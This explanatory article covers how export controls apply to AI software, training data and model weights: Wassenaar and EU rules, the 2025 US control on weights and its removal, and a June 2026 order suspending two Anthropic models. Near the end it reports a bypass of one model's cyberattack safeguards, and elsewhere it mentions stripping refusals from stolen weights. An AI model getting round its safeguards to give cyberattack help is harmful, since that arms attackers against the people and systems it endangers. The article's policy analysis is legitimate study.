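# Export controls and the intangible transfer of AI software and know-how

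## How export controls apply to software and knowledge

Export controls are laws that require a company, university or individual to get a government licence before sending certain items abroad. They cover weapons and their parts, as well as dual-use items, which are goods, software or technical information with both civilian and military uses. Governments use licensing to keep these items from weapons programmes, embargoed states and military rivals. The system works best for physical objects, such as radars, because they are shipped with papers and customs officers can inspect them.

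A trained AI model can be exported without shipping anything physical. Suppose a firm in Munich trains a model to pick out armoured vehicles in drone footage and sells it to a buyer outside the European Union. The product is a file containing mostly model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with the model's architecture and enough computing power run it. An engineer puts the file on a server, the buyer downloads it, and no official sees anything leave. If the model is controlled, the firm still needed a licence. It is often hard to tell whether a model is controlled, because the control lists describe equipment first and cover software and information mostly through their connection to that equipment.

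The sale is an example of an intangible transfer, which means moving software or technical knowledge across borders without a physical object. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives examples of both tangible and intangible transfers. Carrying a CD-ROM of controlled software over a border is a tangible transfer, while emailing controlled technical data or flying abroad to teach a workshop where controlled knowledge comes up is an intangible one.

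US law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, a foreign engineer who reads controlled source code in California has received an export. Bromley and Maletta found that EU member states differ in how they apply controls to releases of this kind, and European companies that also handle US technology have to keep track of their employees' nationalities.

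### Who makes the rules

Four informal groups of states, known as the multilateral export control regimes, agree on most of what national control lists contain. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items in general, so it is the most important of the four for AI. It has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India and most of the EU, but not China. The WTO describes the Arrangement's decisions as consensus-based and politically binding. Each member applies the agreed lists through its own law.

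Wassenaar's treatment of knowledge comes from COCOM, the committee through which Western states restricted trade with the Eastern Bloc from 1950. Bromley and Maletta write that in the 1970s COCOM adopted a General Technology Note, which extended control to technical data and assistance for every item on its lists, "insofar as national legislation allowed". European governments and companies often complained about what the technology controls cost them. In the early 1990s the members narrowed the rule to cover only technology "required" for a controlled item, and all four of today's regimes started from that version. In 2001 Wassenaar's members added that national law should permit controls "irrespective of the way in which the transfer takes place". Under a separate, softer statement, governments are expected to control intangible technology "as far as the scope of their legislation will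 allow".

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) give the dual-use lists legal force, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the regulations. In the EU, the lists take legal force through Regulation 2021/821, whose Annex I is the common control list. The Commission amends that annex by delegated act, which Parliament and the Council have two months to oppose. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts seven such acts under the regulation up to December 2025, six to update the list and one to withdraw Russia from the EU's general export authorisations. Member states have considerable leeway in applying the list and can add to it. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), a state notifies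 its national list, the Commission publishes it, and any other member state may then require a licence for the same items.

Wassenaar works by consensus, so any member can veto additions to its control lists, and Russia has vetoed several since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 EU ministers committed to finding a way to put the blocked controls into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). A recital in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) describes how this was done. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, and the Commission added those items to Annex I alongside the ones that the regimes had formally adopted. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter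 of its 2026 yearbook, reports that a growing number of states outside the EU have also adopted controls on items that Wassenaar members discussed but could not agree on.

WorldECR (2024) reported that the United States and its allies had discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia. Nothing in the following year's record suggests that they carried it out. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) still lists Russia as a member. It also shows that the members can still agree on small changes. They updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

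The arrangement still maintains its lists but has trouble extending them to contested technology, and such additions now happen outside it. The EU's latest update, which the Commission announced in September 2026 and published on 19 November, adds chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes the additions and mentions no AI models among them. The United States had acted alone in January 2025, when it listed the weights of certain advanced models under ECCN 4E091, an entry it removed in November 2026.

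### The legal tests

A control list identifies items by technical parameters. For example, the computer category in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) covers digital computers with an adjusted peak performance, a measure of arithmetic speed, above 70 weighted teraflops. Each category also has subcategories D for software and E for technology. Export controls can cover an AI model in several ways, and it makes sense for an exporter to check them in order.

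The simplest way for export controls to cover software is for the control list to describe the software itself. Few entries do this. The best-known ones cover tools for breaking into computers and are discussed below.

Most controlled software is covered because it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of listed equipment. "Development" covers every phase before serial production, from design research to prototype testing. A program that a manufacturer writes to design computers above the list's threshold would qualify, but the spreadsheet its engineers use for their budget would not. "Specially designed or modified" is hard to apply to cases between these extremes, and some states interpret it strictly while others are more lenient.

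Export controls apply a separate test to technology, which is legally defined as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". This information can be technical data (blueprints, formulae, tables, manuals) or technical assistance (training, consulting, working knowledge). It needs a licence only if it is "required", meaning it is the portion responsible "for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" of a listed item. A computer maker's design for making many processors work together fast enough to exceed the controlled performance level would probably meet this test, but drawings of the cabinet probably would not. Information that meets the test stays controlled even when the recipient intends to use it for an uncontrolled product.

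An unlisted item can still need a licence under a catch-all control, which depends on who will use the item or what they will use it for. The usual triggers are an end use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, and a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

These controls have exemptions that matter a great deal for AI. The lists do not control software or technology "in the public domain", which the EU's Annex I defines as "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as a restriction, but a promise not to pass the material on presumably does. A data set that a laboratory shares only with partners under such a promise would therefore not be exempt. Software that anyone can buy at retail and install without much help from the supplier is also exempt, except for certain information-security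 products, an exception with a long history in the control of encryption.

Basic scientific research is also exempt, but this covers only experimental or theoretical work undertaken mainly to learn about fundamental principles and without a specific practical aim, such as raising a detector's hit rate. The exemption appears in the note on technology but not in the one on software. An AI laboratory that wants to share its results freely is therefore usually safer publishing them than calling them basic research.

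### Algorithms, training data and trained models

None of these definitions was written with machine learning in mind. In a 2026 backgrounder, Kolja Brockmann, a senior researcher at SIPRI, observes that many states are unclear about how the rules apply. An AI model may count as software or as technology. The listed forms of technical data include "models" and "tables", and Brockmann concludes that the list could "conceivably" cover algorithms, training data and finished models. Classification as software or technology determines whether the "specially designed" or the "required" test applies, and whether the research exemption is available.

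Brockmann expects most basic algorithms to fail the "required" test, even where the finished model that uses them would need a licence. A learning method such as a deep neural network is a building block of almost every AI system, civilian or military, so it is hard to call it the portion of the information responsible for a weapon's controlled performance. Most basic algorithms are also open source, so the public-domain exemption would exempt them even if they passed the test.

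Training data starts out just as neutral but tends to become less so as developers select, structure, label, cut down and augment it, because each step reflects what they want the model to do. Aerial photographs could be used to make maps, for example, but once someone has labelled every vehicle in them by type of armour and angle of view, their purpose is fairly plain. Brockmann proposes treating this "growing degree of intentionality" as evidence, so that an exporter or licensing officer can check each stage of development for signs that the data or model enables a particular function in a controlled item. This is easier with defence companies because many of them collect and label their own data or commission proprietary datasets.

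The backgrounder acknowledges that the method works only when the data indicates an intended use. Some learning methods use very large sets of unlabelled data, which reveal little about any one use, and developers train general language models largely in this way. Brockmann therefore treats the method as an aid to the ordinary assessment of an item against the list, not a replacement for it.

### Three models put to the tests

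The control lists probably do not cover a general language model that a company has kept private and sends as a file to a business customer abroad. Wassenaar's computer category has an entry for "neural computers", but it covers hardware that can physically adjust the connections between its components, not a file of weights. Nobody designed the model for a listed item. It may help an engineer who works on one, as a textbook might, but that does not make it "required". However, a catch-all control applies if the company knows that the customer works on nuclear weapons. And if someone trains the model further on a missile maker's guidance data, the result may well be software "specially modified" for a controlled item, whatever the status of the original.

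The model from Munich is treated differently if a company building a guided munition commissioned it, paying for thousands of labelled images of armoured vehicles on which the Munich firm trained the model to steer that munition. The munition is on the military list, which has separate entries for software (ML21) and technology (ML22). Because the model exists to give the weapon one of its functions, there is a strong case that it is specially designed software. The labelled images may need a separate licence as technical data. No exemption applies, since the data is proprietary and the aim is practical. The underlying learning algorithm remains uncontrolled, and the firm could discuss it at a conference in any country.

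If the firm had instead trained the same kind of model on street scenes to count lorries for a road authority, and an arms manufacturer bought it off the shelf, it might do nearly the same job in the munition. But because nobody designed it for a weapon, it would probably not be controlled under the tests unless the buyer's country was under an arms embargo or the end use involved weapons of mass destruction. Two models with similar abilities can therefore be treated differently because their makers built them for different purposes. This seems to me the largest gap in the present rules as they apply to AI, and better guidance would not close it, because it follows from the rules as written.

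One of the few parts of the control list that deal directly with code is relevant to AI models that find flaws in software. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software", the kind of program police and intelligence agencies use to monitor computers and phones remotely. To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also either extract or modify data, or change the normal path of a program so that outside instructions can run.

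The entries do not list intrusion software as such. They cover what surrounds it:

- systems and equipment specially designed to generate, command and control, or deliver it (entry 4.A.5);
- software specially designed for the same purposes (4.D.4);
- technology for its development (4.E.1.c).

Security researchers objected that this language also described their own work, particularly penetration testing (attacking a network to find its weak points) and vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw one has found). The US government delayed implementing the controls and returned to Wassenaar to seek changes. Other members resisted, and the 2016 talks produced only minor adjustments. In 2017 the members added explanatory notes. One exempts software that only delivers updates authorised by a system's owner or administrator. Another excludes vulnerability disclosure and "cyber incident response"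 from the technology controls. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for fixing it.

Whether the controls cover the flaw-finding model depends on what it does with a flaw. If it reads source code and reports errors, it doesn't evade or defeat anything, and its reports to the code's maintainers are the sort of disclosure that the 2017 notes protect. If its developer trained it specifically to write working attacks, it starts to look like software for generating intrusion software, which falls under 4.D.4. The disclosure exemption then does little for the model itself, because it applies to the technology entries and 4.D.4 is a software entry. A general coding model that can also write attacks is harder to classify. "Specially designed" does not fit a product that people mostly use to build websites, so I expect the list's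 wording does not cover it, though a strict licensing authority might disagree.

### Proposals for change

Brockmann's most modest proposal is that states publish guidance on when algorithms, data and models meet the "required" and "specially designed or modified" tests. States could also declare which end uses of AI should trigger controls, perhaps including fully autonomous weapons. After years of discussion, there is still no agreed rule on which military uses of AI are too dangerous to supply, so a licensing officer who has established that a model is controlled may have little basis for deciding whether to refuse a licence. A single government could issue such guidance or declarations without anyone else's consent, but they would harmonise practice only if several governments issued similar ones.

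Export controls could go further by adding list entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition. Brockmann suggests including technical parameters in these entries so that exporters could classify data and models more easily. Adding an entry to the Wassenaar lists would require Russia's agreement. The EU could instead use the route it took in 2025, in which all member states accept a commitment and the Commission adds the item to Annex I. Either way, the entry would need careful drafting. The intrusion-software entries took four years to correct, and they covered a much narrower class of program than facial recognition.

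The proposal most relevant to the lorry-counting model would extend military end-use controls beyond embargoed countries to other high-risk destinations and users where a model might be misused, diverted, or used in grave violations of human rights. The licence requirement would then depend on the customer, even if the developer intended the model for road traffic.

Brockmann warns that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable data and models "without causing serious disruption to AI development and commercial trade", so none of this is a reason to add general models to control lists. Such models are mainly left to end-use controls, whose effectiveness depends on how well the exporter knows the customer.

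## Model weights as files: copying, publication and the 2025 US control

Of everything that goes into an AI model, the weights are the easiest to describe in a control list. Most learning algorithms are public, and many people share the expertise, but the weights are one file, usually held by one company, and a regulator can specify in numbers which files a control covers. A thief would also need the weights, because an untrained model produces meaningless output, and making it useful takes thousands of advanced chips several months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, justified a US control on weights by arguing that a hostile state could copy a model's architecture and code but could not use them without the weights, and could not train its own weights without the chips.

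The difficulty is keeping hold of the file. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A one-gigabit-per-second line can send that in about four and a half hours, and a data centre's 100-gigabit line can send it in less than three minutes. Developers can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, sending it over the one-gigabit line takes a little over an hour.

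A stolen set of weights, unlike a stolen machine tool, can be copied at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains the weights once and has the model's full capabilities permanently. Whoever holds the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. But developers may need copies in foreign data centres to give customers there fast service, so a ban on all exports of weights would have hurt the companies that the United States wanted to keep in the lead.

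### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, calls its controls on model weights the first of their kind. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the parameters of any closed-weight model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The "E" classifies the weights as technology, although BIS described AI models elsewhere in the same document as software programs. Because the entry named the weights themselves, exporters did not have to determine whether they were "required" for listed equipment.

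An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. Under BIS's counting method, a model with N parameters uses 2N operations to process one item of training data, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes another 4N, so training on D items takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, which is just over the 10^26 threshold.

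File size is a poor guide to whether a model exceeds the threshold. Many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on the same 17 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold, but the file is still 2 terabytes.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because weights below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. BIS called the number of operations "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. For a fixed architecture, more computation generally produces a better model, but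 the proxy becomes less accurate as developers learn to reach the same performance with less computation. Developers could also stay under the threshold by training a modest model on the output of a much larger one. Under a technical note addressing this, if more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single closed model, the developer had to add that model's training operations to the total.

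A licence requirement applied to every destination, including allies, but BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed partners: ten of the EU's 27 members, the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without a licence, even at their sites in other countries, though not in Macau or in states under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS would normally deny applications to export weights to companies headquartered anywhere else. A German company could therefore have kept controlled weights in a Warsaw data centre without a licence, while a Polish company using the same data centre would have needed one and probably been refused.

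The exception came with security conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy in a database of AI laws, sets out in full. The recipient had to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how much data could leave through any connection to them. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, access was allowed only through a narrow, reviewed interface. The six-month threshold is strict because a 2-terabyte file can be extracted in that time at about one megabit per second, a small fraction of the speed of an ordinary home broadband connection.

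BIS also exempted from the licence requirement deemed exports to permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner, so an American laboratory did not need a licence for each foreign engineer who worked with its weights.

The rule also applied to models made abroad by foreign companies. Under US "foreign direct product" rules, some goods made abroad with American technology need a US licence. BIS extended this idea to weights by treating the advanced chips in a foreign data centre as part of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. A company in Abu Dhabi that had trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to US rules would have needed a US licence to send the weights to Cairo or to give them to another firm in Abu Dhabi. It would still have needed the licence if it had compressed the model or trained it further.

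Finally, BIS added a warning sign, red flag 28, to its "know your customer" guidance. It applied to cloud companies renting out chips to train a model above the threshold for a customer headquartered outside the listed countries, or for such a customer's US subsidiary. After training, the customer receives the weights and can send them to its parent abroad. BIS told the cloud company to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation. According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, this restricted the training services that cloud companies could sell to Chinese developers, which earlier chip controls had arguably left unrestricted.

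### Open releases and the moving threshold

ECCN 4E091 had two exclusions, and together they tied the control to what anyone could download. The exclusion for published weights followed the general public-domain exemption and applied however much computation had gone into them. It also protected people who build on open models. They could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations of their own training, or a quarter of a second, movable figure if that was higher, before the result counted as controlled. (The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10^25, but the entry itself has the larger number, which is exactly a quarter of the main threshold.)

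That movable figure came from the exclusion for weaker closed models. BIS reasoned that nobody has an incentive to steal a closed model if a better one is free. The entry therefore exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model using the most efficient published methods. A range of common benchmarks determined which published model was most capable.

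If matching a newly published model would take 4 × 10^26 operations, for example, a closed model trained on 3 × 10^26 stops needing a licence once the new model is released. The allowance for people building on open weights also rises, to 10^26. The developer's nationality makes no difference, so a laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris could take American models off the American control list by publishing a strong enough model. The threshold could not come down again later, because BIS specified that improvements in algorithms should not lower it.

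However, the wording did not quite match the reasoning. If the new open model were just as strong, but its makers had trained it with 5 × 10^24 operations and published their methods, others could match it with the same amount of computation. That is far below the main threshold, so the exclusion would release no models from control. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would apparently have stayed controlled even if the open one beat it on every benchmark. This looks like a drafting mistake, because an open release that took less computation to train is at least as good a reason to lift the control as one that took more. BIS could have addressed this in the guidance that exporters were meant to use when classifying their models.

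In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained above 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Closed models still lead at the end of 2026, but only by some months, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models in early December on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. If 4E091 were in force and worked as BIS explained it, it would cover little beyond the newest closed models, those the laboratories have not released, and each model would fall outside the control within months of its debut.

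A control that delays access by a few months could still be useful, because it gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find. BIS also wanted time to understand each generation before it spread. But delay is a much smaller aim than keeping advanced AI from China, and it depends on Chinese laboratories staying behind. If one of them published the strongest model in the world, the entry would have nothing left to protect.

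### The cryptography precedent

The United States had tried to control a freely copied digital product before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption software as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for about three years before the government closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the controls did not cover printed material. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

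Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in *Bernstein v. United States*. He wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A federal court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeal panel agreed that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing. The appeal court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before they did, so the case left less binding law than its reputation suggests. The new rules let anyone export publicly available encryption source code after sending the government a copy or a web address, and required only a one-time review for most retail products.

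Like the encryption program PGP, model weights can be copied perfectly and can't be recalled once published, and controlling them mainly loses domestic firms sales if foreign competitors are exempt. But weights are harder to reproduce. A good programmer abroad could write an encryption program from a textbook, whereas training a model with more than 10^26 operations takes thousands of advanced chips, whose export the United States also controls. A government therefore has some hope of slowing the spread of weights, which it never had with encryption, at least until someone with enough chips publishes a comparable model.

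The free-speech argument doesn't transfer neatly to weights either. The appeal judges in *Bernstein* relied on the fact that cryptographers read and write source code to exchange ideas, whereas nobody reads a trillion numbers that way. The control list still includes a note, which BIS reprinted in the 2025 rule, that it covers encryption software "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value". That description was always strained for source code, but it fits weights fairly well. However, researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a developer who publishes them contributes to a scientific discussion, so a court could rule either way.

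### Should governments control publication?

BIS deliberately left the publication of model weights outside its control. A company needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Warsaw, but it could lawfully have posted the same file online for the whole world, including China. The security conditions ended with a clause stating that nothing in them prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

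People who want export controls to cover published weights argue first that publication cannot be undone. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a hosted model, but it cannot withdraw weights that have been downloaded. When the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, consulted on open weights in 2024, it raised the concerns that adapting an open model to a harmful purpose takes less and less computing power and that nobody monitors what users do with it. The agency mentioned fake intimate images and mass disinformation, and BIS added the more serious possibility of help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Supporters of control therefore see little sense in protecting weights from theft while allowing their owner to publish them.

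Defenders of open weights reply that a control on publication would fall mostly on people doing useful work. BIS accepted much of this. Small research groups use open weights to study safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and small companies have used them for products that the big laboratories lack the expertise to make, such as some of the leading translation applications. Outsiders can also examine an open model instead of relying on its developer's word for how dangerous it is. With a closed model, only the developer, people who negotiate access and people who steal the weights can work with them. Publishing is at least arguably speech, so a licence requirement would invite the kind of lawsuit that the government was losing in 1999.

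Much of the disagreement is about how much a particular release adds to what people can already download. If it adds very little, as is now the case for any American open model weaker than the best Chinese ones, a control has drawbacks and almost no benefit. The security case for a control is much stronger when a model is well ahead of everything public, particularly if tests show that it would help an amateur make a weapon. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and that officials would keep watching. The Trump administration has shown no more interest in restrictions. Its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* interprets as a possible sign that the administration wants more American ones to compete with the Chinese.

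### Non-enforcement and removal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), a law firm's summary from that January, noted considerable opposition from allies and the AI industry, much of it about competitiveness. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

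This announcement did not amend the Export Administration Regulations, and 4E091 stayed in them for another eighteen months. Some commentary nonetheless treats the announcement as the end of the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Commerce rescinded Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, for example, lists it as revoked on 12 May 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about remote computing, which appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS stated there that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. There is therefore no record of licences, refusals or penalties from which to judge how well a control on weights works.

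Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed 4E091 and several licence exceptions, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Model weights no longer have their own entry, so the general tests apply again. Under those tests, an American company that wants to send its strongest closed model to Warsaw probably needs no licence unless it knows of a prohibited end use or user. The government can still impose a requirement on a single company, as it did in June 2026 with an order covering two of Anthropic's models.

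## Remote access: when using a model counts as exporting it

Most people who use a closed-weight model never receive any of its weights. When a customer in Toronto types a question, a server in Virginia runs the model and sends back an answer. A control on weights does not apply to this exchange, yet the customer gets much of what he would get from having the weights. Governments have to decide whether to treat the exchange as an export.

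### The older position

American officials first faced the question when companies began renting out computers and programs over the internet. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took a similar view of hosted software. Letting people abroad use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Businesses came to rely on three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

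In 2016 BIS also clarified what counts as a "release" of technology to a foreign person, the act that constitutes a deemed export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the agency explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing. For example, a foreign engineer who could have opened a folder of controlled drawings but never did has not received an export.

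EU law has broader wording. Under Regulation 2021/821, an export includes "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to people outside the EU. That plainly covers a download link. It is less clear whether the wording covers a program that the customer can run but not copy. Bromley and Maletta found that member states treat software run in the cloud differently. A hosted model could therefore need a licence in one member state but not in another, although both apply the same regulation.

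### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time. On 12 June it received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one named company, without a public rule. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access to it, wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, but not permanent residents.

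Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Thubron notes in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the seriousness of the flaw that led to the export controls. Anthropic restricts Fable 5's help with cyberattacks, and someone had found a way around the restrictions. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) recounts the version given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the bypass, and that it made the model work as a cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls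 only when the company refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It conceded that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually, as with every safeguard in the industry. But it argued that if a narrow bypass was enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new.

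Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to explain if capability was the only concern. Two possible explanations are Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix the flaw and its feud with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted the company earlier that year.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees without a licence, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reproduces part of the letter. Fable 5 stayed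 restricted until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Legion then dropped its suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

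In July Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the letter before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, and that he said the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks". He credited such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but this letter had no interagency review. Kessler said the rules did not require one.

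One congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. An executive order from early June had set up only a voluntary framework for showing new models to officials before release. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The legality of the June letter still matters because BIS evidently thinks it could send another.

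### Was there an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was an EAR provision on foreign military intelligence. Both apply to exports and transfers of an item, so the government still had to identify an item and how it had been exported or transferred.

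The letter named the models as the item. Mayer Brown calls this the first time the Commerce Department treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Technology has to be necessary for developing, producing or using something else, which the letter did not identify. The EAR mention "models" as a form of technical data, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because an is-informed letter can cover unlisted items and a file of weights is plausibly either software or technology. BIS also had a list entry for such files, 4E091, which stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November. But if the weights are the item, Anthropic's customers never received it.

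The government could answer that access is itself a release. But a Fable 5 user sees no weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can use it to partly reconstruct the source code, and the user of a hosted model gets less than that. For customers abroad, the government would have to claim that Anthropic had sent the model out of the country, but that argument contradicts the advisory opinions. The access theory is strongest for employees who handle the weights directly, but Rozenshtein points out that they may include the researchers who could fix the flaw.

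BIS can change its position, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue, as Legion did, that the order exceeded the power Congress had granted, and not just that BIS failed to explain it.

The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could invoke the public-domain exemption because so many people already had access to the models. This is hard to reconcile with the defence that access is not release, since Anthropic can hardly have published the model to users who never received it.

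Rozenshtein suggests that each answer might be technology, which is a more promising theory for the government. Every user plainly receives the answers, so the theory doesn't require stretching the meaning of "release". An answer containing a working attack could well be information for developing intrusion software, which the control list covers, while a bug report to a program's maintainers would fall under the exemption for vulnerability disclosure. But on this theory, Anthropic would need a licence only for certain answers. A ban on all foreign use would make sense only as a precaution, if the company's filters could not block the controlled answers. Whether they could was the factual point in dispute, and the letter did not mention answers.

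The military-intelligence provision lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the finding of such a risk a factual basis. But the letter also applied to customers in countries that are not listed, such as Canada. The government could reply that an intelligence officer in Beijing could evade a narrower ban by opening an account through a front company in Toronto. That is a good reason to check foreign customers, but if it also justified requiring a licence for all of them, a provision about named countries would become a power over trade with the whole world. Mayer Brown calls the requirement unprecedented.

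The emerging-technology section has no such geographical limit, but it requires the government to identify these technologies through an interagency process. Since the letter itself did not go through interagency review, the Commerce Department would have to show that it had identified models of this kind earlier.

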